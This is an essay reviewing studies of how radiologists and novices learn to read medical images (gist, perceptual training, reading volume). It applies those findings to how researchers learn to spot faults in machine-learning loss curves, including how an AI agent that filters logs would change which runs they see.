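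Radiologists often say that an image looks bad before they know why. In 1975 Harold Kundel and Calvin Nodine tested such first impressions in *Interpreting Chest Radiographs Without Visual Search*. They showed ten radiologists normal and abnormal chest films both for 0.2 seconds, too short to search the image, and with no time limit. The radiologists recognised 70% of the abnormal films after 0.2 seconds and 97% with no time limit.

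A hit rate means little by itself, since someone who called every film abnormal would score 100%. Later studies usually report *d′* ("d-prime"), which also takes account of false alarms:

*d′* = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate),

where *z* converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. A reader who flags 69% of abnormal images and 31% of normal ones scores 0.5 − (−0.5) = 1, and guessing scores 0. If the reader's suspicion follows two normal curves of equal width, one for each kind of image, then AUC = Φ(*d′*/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The *d′* values below come from several studies that Raat, Kyle-Davidson and Evans (2023) cite in *Using global feedback to induce learning of gist of abnormality in mammograms*, and the AUCs follow from the formula.

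| What the radiologists saw | Viewing time | *d′* | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest films | 0.2 s | 1.0 | 0.76 |
| Chest films | unlimited | 2.5 | 0.96 |
| Mammograms (breast X-rays) with a lesion | 0.5 s | 1.14 | 0.79 |
| Mammograms with a lesion | unlimited | 1.9 | 0.91 |
| The opposite breast, with no lesion | 0.5 s | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| Mammograms from years before a cancer appeared | 0.5 s | 0.21 | 0.56 |

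Radiologists judge medical images far better than chance at a glance, but far worse than with a proper look. One of the researchers told WBUR (2016) that radiologists got about 75% of mammograms right in half a second, when half of the images showed cancer. That roughly matches a *d′* of 1.14, which corresponds to 72% correct for an unbiased reader. The radiologists had about 20 years of experience on average, according to BWH Bulletin's *Radiologists Detect Breast Cancer in ‘Blink of an Eye’* (2016).

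Psychologists call this first impression of the whole image *gist*. A person forms it in a fraction of a second, before any detailed search. To find out what gist consists of, Evans and colleagues altered the mammograms in four experiments. Each image appeared for half a second, and the radiologist then rated how abnormal it was.

Radiologists still beat chance when the left and right breasts came from different women, and when they saw only one breast, so they were not relying solely on a mismatch between the two. Fine detail mattered most. Blurring the images so that only coarse structure remained reduced *d′* from 1.06 to 0.26, whereas removing the coarse structure made no significant difference. In the last experiment, radiologists saw only small squares, each covering about an eighth of a breast. Even squares without a tumour, from either breast of a woman with cancer, gave a *d′* of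 0.33 to 0.40. The signal therefore seems to lie in the texture of the tissue across both breasts. Tissue density did not explain it.

The signal may even appear before the tumour. In *Radiologists can detect the ‘gist’ of breast cancer before any overt signs*, Brennan, Gandomkar and colleagues (2018) briefly showed 23 radiologists old mammograms that had been read as normal, from women who later developed cancer. Radiologists rate such images as more abnormal than those of women who stay healthy, but the difference is slight (see the last row of the table).

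Researchers disagree about whether a glance also reveals where an abnormality is. In Evans and colleagues' experiments, radiologists who had correctly sensed an abnormality did no better than chance at marking its location. *Exploring the effect of context and expertise on attention* reports that in chest films, by contrast, a nodule shown for only 200 milliseconds drew radiologists' attention to its location, even when it was irrelevant to their task. The kind of abnormality may explain the conflict, because a compact nodule is easier to locate. According to *Finding cancer in mammograms*, an earlier study by Evans with the same chance-level result used subtle masses and tissue distortions, which experts struggle to locate even with unlimited time.

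First impressions are also inconsistent. In *Reliability of radiologists’ first impression when interpreting a screening mammogram*, 39 radiologists rated the same mammograms on two occasions, each time after a half-second look. On a scale where 1 means perfectly repeatable, only 13 reached 0.6, the usual minimum for a reliable measure, and none reached 0.75, which counts as good. Agreement between different radiologists was only 0.31. The radiologists with the most accurate impressions were also more consistent. A researcher who trusts hunches about training runs could check their consistency by rating a set of old curves twice, some weeks apart.

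A glance would also make a poor screening test. Suppose 300 women out of 100,000 have cancer, and a reader has a hit rate of 69% and a false-alarm rate of 31%. The reader would flag 207 women with cancer and about 30,900 without, so only 0.7% of the flagged women would have cancer. Real screening in North America recalls about 10% of women and misses 20 to 30% of cancers, so just over 2% of the recalled women have cancer. The comparison is rough, because experimenters do not choose their images to match a clinic's, but it suggests that a careful look helps mainly by removing two thirds of the false alarms.

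### A gorilla in the lungs

Radiologists searching carefully can also miss things they aren't looking for. For *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again*, Drew, Võ and Wolfe (2013) asked 24 radiologists to look for small nodules in lung CT scans, which are stacks of cross-sections that the reader scrolls through. The researchers had inserted a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average nodule, into the last scan. Twenty of the 24 did not notice it, though eye tracking showed that most of them had looked straight at it.

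This fits with the flash experiments because the radiologists were looking for nodules, which a gorilla does not resemble, rather than judging whether anything was wrong. Waite and colleagues explain that experts learn which parts of an image to ignore, which makes them efficient but can make them miss unexpected findings. The study shows that radiologists can look directly at something large without seeing it, but it doesn't measure how often they overlook an unexpected disease, because a gorilla in a lung has no medical meaning.

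By analogy, someone who checks a dashboard for loss spikes might fail to notice that the validation loss is identical to the training loss at every step, which would suggest that the same data has ended up in both. Going through the plots in a fixed order is an obvious precaution, and radiology teachers recommend something similar, but the evidence for it is weak. In one study that Waite and colleagues describe, students who had learned to inspect chest films in a set order covered more of each film than untrained students but read the films no better.

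Radiologists' visual skill is also narrow. In another experiment in the same review, they were no better than other people at finding Waldo, the hidden character in the children's picture books. Similarly, practice with one kind of training plot may not help researchers read very different ones.

### Teaching with right and wrong answers

People with no medical training can learn part of the radiologist's skill within days. Hegdé (2020), in *Deep learning can be used to train naïve, nonprofessional observers*, trained 14 adults on mammograms. (The "deep learning" in the title refers to people learning from labelled examples.) The participants looked at each image for as long as they liked, said whether it showed cancer, and heard a sound if they were right. Nobody told them what to look for. They practised in blocks of 48 images until they scored a *d′* of at least 1.35 in three consecutive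 blocks on one day. That score corresponds to catching 75% of cancers with a 25% false-alarm rate.

All 14 people who stayed in the experiment reached the target, but three others left before reaching it. The fastest learner needed 12 blocks and the slowest 39, or 576 to 1,872 images, with an average of nearly 1,200. (Raat and colleagues cite Hegdé's range as 288 to 936, which would be right if a block had 24 images.) After training, the learners did much better than before on images that Hegdé had kept out of the training. But Hegdé had picked cancers that are easy to see. The region of interest in every image was at least 200 pixels wide, and the signs were distinct specks or lumps.

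One learner improved in two stages, at first mainly by raising fewer false alarms and only later by catching more cancers. According to Hegdé, beginners flag whatever stands out, such as a dense patch of tissue, and soon find out that this is a poor guide. Learning what does indicate cancer takes longer. Newcomers to training runs may well start the same way, by treating every jump in the gradient norm as a serious problem.

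Raat and colleagues attempted the harder task of teaching novices the gist of an abnormal mammogram. Fifteen people took part in nine training sessions of 720 mammograms, or about 6,500 viewings per person. Some images had visible lesions, while others had none but came from the opposite breast of a woman with cancer or from a scan years before a cancer appeared. Participants saw each image for at most 2.5 seconds, and for less time as they improved. After each image, they learned only whether their answer was right and whether the image was normal.

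On a separate test with half-second flashes, average *d′* rose only from 0.27 to 0.38, an increase that could be due to chance. AUC hardly changed, from 0.582 to 0.589. The researchers then divided the participants into nine "learners", whose scores had tended to rise over the nine training sessions, and six "non-learners", whose scores had not. The learners' *d′* on the test had improved by 0.21, and they also did better on images with no visible lesion.

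The researchers identified the learners from their training sessions but measured their gain on separate tests, which guards against circularity. When they sorted 1,000 simulated groups of random guessers the same way, the simulated "learners" showed no gain. A real difference between people is therefore plausible, though nine learners is a small group. These nine were already above chance on the lesion-free images before training, so they may have started with an advantage.

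Most of the gain was gone after 7 to 10 days without practice. The researchers take this as a sign that gist needs regular exposure, whereas people would probably have remembered a simple rule. If experienced researchers sense something equally diffuse in a training run, newcomers will probably learn it slowly and lose it after a break.

### More images or more repetition

Anyone teaching people to read loss curves from an archive has to choose between showing a few runs many times and showing many runs a few times. Sha, Toh and colleagues (2020), in *Perceptual learning in the identification of lung cancer in chest radiographs*, tested two such schedules on 60 novices. On each trial, the novice saw a normal chest film next to one with a tumour and clicked on the film that seemed abnormal. A red frame then marked the correct film. Next, the novice clicked on the suspected tumour, and another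 frame showed its actual location.

Everyone did 180 trials a day for four days. One group practised with 30 normal and 30 cancerous films and saw each film six times a day. The other practised with 60 of each kind and saw each film three times a day. The researchers then tested both groups on single films, some familiar and some new, without feedback.

Before training, the novices could not tell the films apart. By the end, the group with fewer films had an average *d′* of about 1.3 on the films it had practised with, against 0.8 for the other group. On new films, both groups scored about 0.8, so the extra repetition had made the first group better only at films it already knew. Psychologists call improvement on unpractised cases *transfer*, and it is what matters for anyone who will have to read new images.

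Four days of practice did not help novices with the hardest cases. They flagged 66% of the new films with the most obvious tumours but only 41% of those with the faintest, the same rate at which they flagged normal films.

The researchers also tested novices on parts of films to find out what they had learned. A square cut tightly around the tumour was of little use to them, but one twice as wide, which included some of the surrounding tissue, worked well even for new films. The useful cue was therefore probably the contrast between the tumour and its surroundings. When the researchers removed the tumour from the films, novices could still classify those they had practised with, but not new ones, because they had memorised accidental details such as a slightly darker rib cage. A newcomer who studied the same 30 archived runs again and again could likewise learn that the run with a kink at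 step 40,000 is the one that failed, and only a test on unfamiliar runs would reveal the mistake.

Chen, HolcDorf and colleagues (2017), in *Perceptual training to improve hip fracture identification in conventional radiographs*, trained novices to spot broken hips in X-rays and, unlike Sha and colleagues, found that practice with more images led to better transfer. Sha and colleagues compared only two schedules, with the same total number of trials, so they may have missed the range where variety matters. Thirty lungs may already differ in most of the ways that a learner needs to see. Neither study supports drilling a very small set.

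The hip task was also much easier, since a break in a bone is a clear sign in a predictable place. The five best novices reached about 90% accuracy within an hour, close to the 94% of trained radiologists. The number of cases a beginner needs evidently depends on the task, so figures from one kind of image are a poor guide to another.

Learning may also depend on how the image looks on the screen. Sha and colleagues describe an experiment by Sowden, Davies and Roling in which people spent four days learning to find specks of calcium in mammograms. On the fifth day, the researchers swapped light and dark in the images. The participants did better than on the first day but worse than on the fourth, so part of what they had learned depended on how the images were displayed.

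### What speeds up learning

All of these novices learned the correct answer within moments, which seldom happens at work. A radiologist may wait months to hear how a case turned out, or never hear. Marris, Perfors and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the effectiveness of different perceptual training methods*, consider quick feedback one of the main advantages of this kind of training. Archived training runs could also provide quick feedback if the learner saw a run up to some point, made a judgement, and then saw the rest.

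Seeing the image again once they know the answer also seems to help learners. In a second experiment, Hegdé showed 11 people each mammogram a second time with the suspicious region outlined. They reached the target after 14.9 blocks on average, compared with 24.7 in the first experiment. However, Hegdé did not assign people to the two experiments at random, and the second used a sharper screen, which could account for some of the difference.

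It is harder to judge whether side-by-side comparison helps. It should, because it shows differences that are hard to remember from one image to the next, and Sha and colleagues' novices learned well from pairs. Marris and colleagues tried it on a more difficult task, grading the amount of fat in a liver from ultrasound images on a scale from 1 to 7. In one experiment, 90 novices graded one liver at a time and then saw the correct grade. After 400 trials, which took about an hour, their average error had fallen by 0.7 of a grade, to about 1.2. The five experts who had graded the images were off by about 0.75.

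In a separate experiment, 71 novices saw two livers at once and chose the one that matched a given grade. The pairs became more alike as the novices improved. They learned to tell very similar livers apart, but their error on the grading test fell by only 0.3. They had never practised grading a single liver, and they saw fewer views of each one. So people should probably practise the task they will have to do. Picking the healthier of two loss curves is different from looking at one curve and deciding whether to stop the run.

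Marris and colleagues then asked the experts what they looked at, and the experts named three features, including the brightness of the tissue. The researchers tried teaching these features to another 200 novices, some with arrows and written explanations on each image, some one feature at a time, and some with both. None of these methods worked better than practice with feedback alone. Annotations have helped in other studies, where the learner had only one thing to find, such as an inflamed appendix. The liver experts were doing something more complicated, reasoning about how each image came to look as it did. For instance, they might notice that the operator had set the ultrasound machine's amplification too high, and then change which cues they relied on.

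Mixing categories also helps learners notice differences. Kang and Pashler (2012), in *Learning painting styles*, found that people learned to recognise painters' styles better when works by different painters alternated than when each painter's works were shown together. The benefit came from the contrast between painters, not from the extra time between works by the same painter. Hatala, Brooks and Norman (2003) found a similar benefit with electrocardiograms, which are line traces of the heart's electrical activity and look much more like loss curves than mammograms do. Medical students who practised with the diagnoses mixed together read new traces more accurately than students who practised one diagnosis at a time. For training runs, this would mean mixing narrow spikes, wide spikes, harmless plateaus and slow divergences in one session.

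Philip Kellman, Sally Krasne and their collaborators combine several of these methods in *adaptive learning modules*. *Applying perceptual and adaptive learning techniques for teaching introductory histopathology* (Krasne, Hillman and colleagues, 2013) describes a module that teaches medical students to recognise diseased tissue under a microscope, using 261 images of injured, inflamed, cancerous and normal tissue. The student classifies an image, sees the answer at once and moves on to a different image. The software tracks the student's accuracy and speed in each category, and uses them to select the next category and set how soon an old one returns. Measuring speed matters because two students with the same accuracy may differ greatly in fluency.

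Students became more accurate and much faster. Six to seven weeks later they still did far better on unfamiliar images than at the start, unlike Raat and colleagues' learners. However, tissue types are easier to see than the gist of a mammogram, and medical students can connect them with their lectures. The study compared students with their own earlier scores, so it shows that the module works but not that adaptive scheduling beats practice in random order.

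### When one sentence is enough

A short instruction can sometimes replace most of the practice. Commercial hatcheries sort day-old chicks by sex, and the difference is so hard to see that people long believed it took years to learn. Professionals look at the chick's genital opening for less than half a second and are right more than 98% of the time. For *Sexing Day-Old Chicks*, Biederman and Shiffrar (1987) worked out with a veteran's help what the professionals were looking at. They then asked novices to judge the sex of chicks in 18 photographs, which included some rare and difficult cases. The novices got about 60% right. After a short instruction that pointed out one small structure, which bulges in males and is flat or sunken in females, they judged the photographs again and got 84% right, comparable to professionals on the same pictures.

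The instruction worked because the novices had to judge only one feature, in one place, with a simple contrast that words could describe. They could already tell a bulge from a hollow and only needed to know where to look. The liver task had none of these advantages, because its features varied by degrees and the meaning of each depended on the others and on the machine's settings. The chick novices were looking at still photographs, whereas professionals handle about a thousand live birds an hour, and that speed presumably takes practice even with the instruction.

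Some of the knowledge needed to read a training run can be put into words, like the rule for chicks. One example is that the gradient norm often climbs as the learning rate decays. Judging how long a spike in progress will last seems more like the liver task, which takes practice. A sensible course would start with what teachers can explain and use practice for the rest.

### How loss curves differ from scans

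A mammogram contains millions of pixels, and no one has yet put into words the texture that indicates a cancer. A loss curve is one line, so it has less for the eye to discover, and a program can measure much of it directly, as the spike test in the K2 reports does. Newcomers might therefore learn to read the visible shapes faster than novices learned to read mammograms. The line may also contain no hidden signal comparable to the texture of breast tissue, in which case nobody will find one by looking at more runs. The flash experiments cannot settle whether it does, because they show only that radiologists have learned to use a signal that exists in breast tissue.

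Context matters more for training runs than for mammograms. A radiologist who sees a mammogram for half a second already knows what kind of picture it is and how breasts usually look. In the same time, someone looking at a loss curve may not be able to read the axis, let alone check the learning-rate schedule, the smoothing setting or whether the data has just changed. In this respect, loss curves are more like liver ultrasounds, where experts first had to work out how the image was made.

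Another difference is that a scan is finished when the radiologist sees it, while a training run is still going when the researcher looks at it, so waiting another hundred steps may answer the question. The novices in these experiments also only had to classify images, not decide what to do about them.

An experiment could separate the effect of perceptual skill from that of background knowledge. Researchers and novices would judge the same archived curves twice, first with only the line and then with the schedule, data changes and display settings shown beside it. If the researchers outperformed the novices only in the second round, newcomers would gain more from studying how runs are set up than from looking at more curves.

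## Studies of how many cases a reader needs

Novices in laboratory studies practise for a few days on images that an experimenter has chosen and labelled, whereas professionals learn over years from the cases they see at work. To find out how much experience professionals need, some researchers have followed trainees from case to case, and others have compared professionals who read many images with those who read few. All of these studies used medical images, so their numbers are only a rough guide to how many training runs a researcher needs to see.

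### How trainees improve

Fatty deposits in the neck arteries, called carotid plaques, can cause strokes. In *Inter-reader agreement in multimodality imaging of carotid plaque-RADS*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) tracked nine doctors as they graded these plaques on a four-level risk scale that dates from 2024. Three doctors worked with ultrasound, three with CT and three with MRI. Each group had a beginner, someone with three to five years of experience and an expert with at least ten. The doctors graded scans of 250 patients in batches of 50, and the less experienced ones discussed their results with a trainer after each batch.

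The researchers compared these grades with the joint verdict of two MRI experts. They measured agreement with κ (kappa), which is 0 when people agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 when they always agree.

| Reader | Batch 1 | Batch 2 | Batch 3 | Batch 4 | Batch 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ultrasound beginner | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Ultrasound expert | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
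| CT beginner | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| CT expert | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| MRI beginner | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.75 |

Most of the doctors levelled off after 100 to 150 patients, and the ultrasound beginner after about 200. These figures are uncertain because each row is one person and each κ has a margin of error of up to about 0.1, so chance could easily make a plateau appear a batch early or late. The patients had nearly four plaques each, so 150 patients meant almost 600 gradings. The experts improved too, so some of the gain probably came from getting used to the new scale rather than from seeing plaques better.

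A plateau can also reflect the limits of the image. When the researchers compared the ultrasound beginner with the ultrasound expert instead, κ levelled off at about 0.75. Much of the shortfall in the table therefore comes from ultrasound, which can't show everything that MRI can. Similarly, no amount of practice would teach someone who saw only loss curves to tell apart Schneider, Dangel and Hennig's two look-alike runs.

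Eighteen trainee paediatricians, who practised on 234 X-rays of children's ankles, improved more slowly. They judged whether each ankle was normal, marked any abnormality, and then saw the answer and a radiologist's report. Their cumulative hit rate, which counts all the cases so far, was 50% after 20 cases, 54% after 50 and 60% after 234. A cumulative rate lags behind the learner's current skill, much as a smoothed loss curve lags behind the raw one. If abnormal ankles came up evenly throughout, the trainees caught about 50% of them in the first 20 cases, 57% in the next 30 and 62% in the rest. They were still improving at the end. But more than two in five eligible trainees never finished, and those who dropped out may have been the slower learners.

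Ankle X-rays seem to be unusually difficult to read. *Competency Based Learning of Pediatric Musculoskeletal Radiographs Using ImageSim*, by Boutis, Lee and colleagues, reports that trainees reached a set standard on other parts of children's skeletons after about 120 cases each, or roughly an hour of practice, but took longer on ankles.

The gains shrink over several years of training. Ravesloot, van der Schaaf and colleagues (2017) analysed five years of results for 577 Dutch radiology trainees in *Predictors of Knowledge and Image Interpretation Skill Development in Radiology Residents*. The trainees take the same national test twice a year, and it subtracts wrong answers from right ones. Scores on questions about images rose by 16.8 percentage points in the first year, and according to Waite and colleagues the rate of improvement then halved each year. The estimated ceiling was a score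 of 55.8%, equivalent to answering every question and getting 78% right.

The best and worst training hospitals differed by as much as 23.2 points, more than a typical trainee gains in the first year. Some hospitals may teach better, have more instructive cases, or attract stronger trainees. Whatever the reason, years of training are a poor substitute for measuring skill directly. *Learning curves for point-of-care ultrasound image acquisition for novice learners* notes that additional teaching may get a learner past a plateau.

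### Learning where to look

Trainees may learn where to look before they learn to interpret what they see. *The Development of Expertise in Radiology* (2016) tracked the eyes of 20 doctors as they checked 30 chest X-rays for a collapsed lung. The AUC was 0.66 for new doctors, 0.69 for slightly more experienced doctors, 0.79 for radiology trainees and 0.95 for consultants. The radiology trainees were much less accurate than the consultants, yet the two groups' eye movements did not differ significantly. In a follow-up, *Influence of radiology expertise on the perception of nonmedical images* (2017), Kelly, Rainford and colleagues asked the same doctors to find hospitals on maps, and the consultants had no advantage.

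With only four radiology trainees and five consultants, the researchers could easily have missed a real difference in gaze. But other evidence also suggests that people can move their eyes similarly and still differ in accuracy. Waite and colleagues describe a study in which technicians with over ten years' experience checking X-ray quality moved their eyes much like qualified radiologists, but were less accurate than radiologists still in training. Donovan found only a non-significant tendency for more expert observers to look at a lung nodule sooner, even though they made better decisions about it.

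A newcomer to training runs could probably learn within weeks to check the gradient norm after every loss spike by watching a colleague. The habit would look like expertise, but learning to interpret the gradient norm could take much longer.

### Do people who read more read better?

Most countries require radiologists to read between 2,000 and 5,000 mammograms a year, according to the Canadian Partnership Against Cancer's *Improving ACRs*, while the United States requires only 960 every two years.

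The largest body of evidence comes from Norway. RSNA's *Research Shows Connection Between Radiology Reading Volume and False-Positive Rates in Mammography* describes an analysis of nearly 2.4 million readings by 121 radiologists. Radiologists raised false alarms for 6.7% of healthy women at 500 cumulative readings and 3.6% at 20,000. The hit rate stayed at 88 to 89%, so *d′* rose from about 2.7 to 3.0 with forty times as many readings. Radiologists who read more than 10,000 mammograms a year began to miss more cancers, which the researchers attributed to fatigue.

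Reading more cases seems to give these radiologists a better knowledge of what healthy tissue looks like. The Group Health Research Institute reports a similar result from Diana Buist's study of 120 American radiologists. Those who read more mammograms raised fewer false alarms without missing more cancers.

Molins, Macià and colleagues (2008) dispute the importance of reading volume in *Association between Radiologists' Experience and Accuracy in Interpreting Screening Mammograms*. They gave the same 200 mammograms to 21 radiologists who read mammograms routinely and 7 who did not. Both groups caught about 85% of the cancers, but the routine readers raised false alarms for 34% of the healthy women, compared with 44% for the others. Among the routine readers, those who read more than 5,000 mammograms a year did no better than those who read fewer.

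The conflict may be smaller than it seems. Every routine reader in Molins and colleagues' study read at least 1,890 mammograms a year, whereas the Norwegian analysis found the gain between 100 and 4,000 a year. Over that range, the false-alarm rate fell only from 5.3% to 4%, a difference that a study of 21 people could hardly detect. The problem may be very low volume. AuntMinnie's *Reading volume affects mammography performance* reports that radiologists who read fewer than 1,000 a year did not necessarily get better over their careers.

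### Better readers or better practice

None of these studies assigned radiologists to read more or fewer mammograms, so the link between volume and accuracy doesn't prove that practice improves accuracy. Good readers may choose breast imaging, or their departments may send them more mammograms. AuntMinnieEurope's *Is there a sweet spot for mammography volume* notes that the Norwegian researchers had no data on the radiologists' age, training or experience. Buist's team simulated a minimum of 1,000 screening mammograms a year in the United States and estimated that it would spare more than 71,000 women a false alarm. But if low-volume radiologists read few mammograms because they are less interested or less well trained, making them read more might achieve little.

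Reading volume also doesn't measure how much feedback a reader gets. When a radiologist recalls a woman for more tests, a different radiologist may interpret the new images, and the first may never learn the result. Buist, Anderson and Smith (2014), in *Effect of Radiologists’ Diagnostic Work-up Volume on Interpretive Performance*, compared 96 radiologists by how often they followed up their own recalls. Those who did so more than 50 times a year caught 87.0% of cancers, compared with 81.1% for those who did so 25 times or fewer. Their false alarm rate was also higher, at 10.3% compared with 6.7%.

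Both groups had a *d′* of about 2.4, so they were equally good at telling cancers from healthy tissue, though Buist and colleagues take their results as support for the idea that feedback improves performance. The radiologists who saw more of their own outcomes recalled women more readily, which may be a sensible response to seeing cancers confirmed. They were also more likely to have specialist training and to read a lot of mammograms, so feedback may not explain even this difference in caution.

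Molins and colleagues found fewer false alarms among radiologists who followed up the women they had recalled. However, 18 of the 21 routine readers did this, so the finding rests on a comparison with only three who didn't. Khan, Smith and Wason, in *Symposium Mammographicum Conference 2021* (2021), describe something closer to an experiment, at a hospital in Bradford where some readers had recalled more than 5% of women for years despite mentoring. The hospital asked these readers to review images that they had recalled but two other readers had judged normal. Their average recall rate fell from 5.3% to 4.7% when they read an image first, and from 5.6% to 3.9% when they read it second, and stayed lower for two years. The study had no comparison group, and a lower recall rate is an improvement only if the readers still catch as many cancers, which the summary doesn't report.

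The psychologist Anders Ericsson argued that expertise comes from *deliberate practice*, which involves tasks designed to improve a particular skill, immediate and detailed feedback, and the chance to try again. He would have expected reading many cases to do little by itself. Waite and colleagues largely agree, and cite a study in which a first-year trainee found more lung nodules than a chest specialist did. But a first-year trainee has had little time for practice of any kind, so differences in aptitude explain the result at least as well.

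The evidence on aptitude is mixed. Novices who are good at remembering unfamiliar objects tend to be somewhat better at finding nodules. In another study that Waite and colleagues describe, scores on a hidden-figures test predicted how well medical students found nodules, but not how well trainees or qualified radiologists did, so training may remove an early advantage. Readers probably learn more from a given number of cases through deliberate practice, but these studies can't show how much of the difference between readers it explains.

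### Why the counts range from 13 to 20,000

*Emergency medicine residents’ learning curve in diagnosing deep vein thrombosis* estimates, from a model fitted to four trainees' results, that they needed 13 cases to learn to diagnose clots in leg veins. The Norwegian researchers recommend reading more than 20,000 mammograms. Both figures can be right because they are answers to different questions.

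The figures differ partly because the studies use different standards. The figure of 13 is for a success rate of 90%, and 95% would take 18. The Norwegian figure is for the best performance the researchers observed, which radiologists reached long after they became competent. The number needed also depends on how difficult the cases are, even within a single job. Diagnostic Imaging reports a study in which radiologists who read 100 mammograms a week caught 80% of cancers overall, but needed to read 150 a week to catch 80% of those that appear as specks of calcium.

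Prevalence may be the main reason for the gap. Norwegian radiologists detect nearly five cancers per 1,000 readings, so 20,000 readings contain only about 100 detected cancers. In Zhang and colleagues' study, a third of the plaques were in the highest risk category, so a doctor who graded 150 patients saw about 190 plaques in that category. The carotid beginner therefore had more practice with serious abnormalities than the radiologist who had read 20,000 mammograms.

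Reading healthy cases still helps, since radiologists who read more cases improve mostly by raising fewer false alarms. *Interpretation difficulty of normal versus abnormal radiographs using a pediatric example* reports that some normal X-rays were among the hardest to read, and that trainees learned from both normal and abnormal ones. It suggests including more normal images in some teaching collections.

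The number of cases a reader needs grows with the number of categories. Someone who only has to say whether a run is healthy can pool every fault into one class, but someone who has to name the fault needs examples of each. Those examples are useful only if the reader gets feedback on them. A researcher who glances at a plot and never hears how the run ended does not find out whether the judgement was right.

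### A year of training runs

Suppose a researcher looks at 20 training runs a week for 50 weeks a year, or 1,000 runs a year. If 5% are abnormal and there are ten equally common kinds of fault, the researcher sees 50 faulty runs a year, five of each kind. Seeing 100 of each kind would take 20 years.

Real faults would not be equally common. If half of the 50 cases were loss spikes, the other nine kinds would share 25 cases, fewer than three each on average. A fault that occurs once a year on average has a 37% chance of not appearing in a given year. So a researcher with several years' experience may be an expert on loss spikes and a novice at almost everything else, and a count of 1,000 runs a year would not show this.

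Suppose an AI agent reads all the logs and forwards only the runs it flags. It misses a fifth of the faults and wrongly flags 4% of the healthy runs. In a third arrangement, the agent sends written summaries and no plots.

| What the researcher receives | Healthy curves seen | Faulty curves seen | Of each kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every plot | 950 | 50 | 5 |
| Plots of flagged runs | 38 | 40 | 4 |
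| Summaries only | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the researcher sees only flagged runs, they still see most of the faults but miss 96% of the healthy curves. The 38 healthy curves that remain are unrepresentative, because each looked suspicious enough for the agent to flag it. Half the runs the researcher sees are now faulty, up from one in twenty. If the mammogram findings apply here, the researcher's idea of normal variation would suffer most. The researcher also gets no practice at noticing faults, because every plot has already been flagged.

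The average of four per kind assumes that the agent misses faults at random. The agent could instead catch eight kinds every time and never catch the other two. It would still miss a fifth of the faults, but the researcher would see five examples of each of the eight kinds and none of the other two, so nobody would be learning to recognise those two.

A researcher who reads only the summaries can still learn how often the agent reports each fault, and can pick up rules such as "loss spikes often follow a change of batch size", but gets no practice in recognising the shapes.

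Keeping up the practice would take very little time. The trainees who read normal and abnormal X-rays took just under 30 seconds per case. At 30 seconds a plot, all 1,000 runs would take a little over eight hours a year. A quicker compromise would be to forward the flagged runs plus two others chosen at random each week. That would add about 100 curves a year, nearly all healthy, and help the researcher remember what normal looks like. It would be a poor check on the agent, though, since those curves would contain only about one of the ten faults it had missed.

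An agent could also increase the number of faulty runs a researcher sees. If it read 20,000 runs from across a company and missed the same share of faults, it could collect 800 faulty runs a year, or 80 of each kind. A researcher could look through all of them in under seven hours. So the effect on human skill depends more on which plots the agent shows researchers than on whether it reads the logs.

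### Runs too large to practise on

Repetition can't teach anyone to read the largest training runs, because there are too few of them. If a laboratory started three a year, someone who watched every one for a decade would see 30, and if 5% were abnormal, only one or two of those would be faulty. The real share may well be higher for runs at the edge of what is possible, but the runs also change from year to year, so the newest may differ in size, data mixture and optimiser from those the researcher remembers.

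A large run contains many smaller events, but they all come from one model with one set-up. K2-Horizon's largest run, for example, had 83 spike episodes, which are more than enough to show an observer how that run behaves. For learning about other models, though, they are like 83 scans of the same patient. Someone could learn from them what that model's spikes usually do and still be misled about the next model's.

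Researchers who see too few training runs in their own work can practice on archived logs. *A think-aloud study to inform the design of radiograph interpretation practice* reports a similar shortage among doctors, who often don't see enough cases at work to become experts. As a remedy, it describes a digital library of hundreds of images with verified diagnoses, which can include examples of every relevant type.

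A comparable library of training runs might hold 30 examples of each of the ten faults and 300 healthy runs, including some that look alarming. At 30 seconds each, a newcomer could go through all 600 in five hours. At the rate in the invented year above, it would take six years to see 30 examples of each fault. Half of the library's runs are faulty, so the newcomer would also need to know that real runs fail less often. Waite and colleagues describe an experiment in which radiologists who expected more abnormalities searched X-rays for longer, and a follow-up in which they became less confident that normal images were normal. A final set in which 5% of the runs are faulty would help to correct the newcomer's expectations.

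Labelling the runs would be the hard part, because no test can confirm the cause of a loss spike the way a biopsy can confirm a cancer. A library could more safely label what happened next, such as whether the loss recovered within 100 steps. Even that is impossible if engineers rolled the run back before the outcome was clear.

Small runs can fill this gap because they cost little, so an instructor can spoil them deliberately by setting the learning rate too high, corrupting some of the data or letting validation text leak into the training set. The instructor then knows for certain what caused the problem, whereas radiologists usually can't be certain about their teaching cases. Some of the patterns that matter do appear at small scale. The late rise in gradient norm that Defazio reported and the slow divergence that Chen and colleagues reported both occurred in models with fewer than half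 a billion parameters.

Skill with small runs may not carry over to large ones. Faults that arise only after months of training, or only on thousands of chips, won't show up in a run that takes an afternoon. Radiology gives some reason for caution even when two tasks involve similar images. Waite and colleagues cite two studies that found only a moderate correlation between how well radiologists screen mammograms and how well they interpret the follow-up images of women who have been recalled.

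## Observations of people reading training runs

Hardly anyone has tested the people who read training runs, although psychologists have tested radiologists for fifty years. One controlled study compares people with more and less deep learning experience, but it addresses curve reading only indirectly. The other evidence comes from small studies by people who built debugging tools and from teams' records of their own runs. All of it concerns real training runs rather than analogies from other fields, but much of it is anecdotal.

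### Thirty-one people and a cancel button

In *Black Magic in Deep Learning*, Anand, Wang and colleagues (2020) asked 31 people to tune the same small neural network by choosing its *hyperparameters*, the settings fixed before training, such as the learning rate and batch size. The network trained on 13,000 examples to sort photographs into ten classes.

Participants used a web page with 15 settings. They had to fill in four, including the optimiser and the number of passes through the data. The other 11 started at common defaults, which participants could change. The researchers didn't reveal the name of the dataset or the design of the network, so nobody could copy settings known to work. Everyone used the same kind of hardware and the same random seed.

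Participants could watch the network's loss as it trained and cancel the run if it didn't look promising. If they let it finish, they saw its accuracy on a validation set and could try again. They had up to 120 minutes, so cancelling a bad run early left time for more attempts. Together they tried 463 configurations, about 15 each. At the end, each person submitted one configuration, which the researchers trained ten times with different seeds to measure its accuracy on 500 new images.

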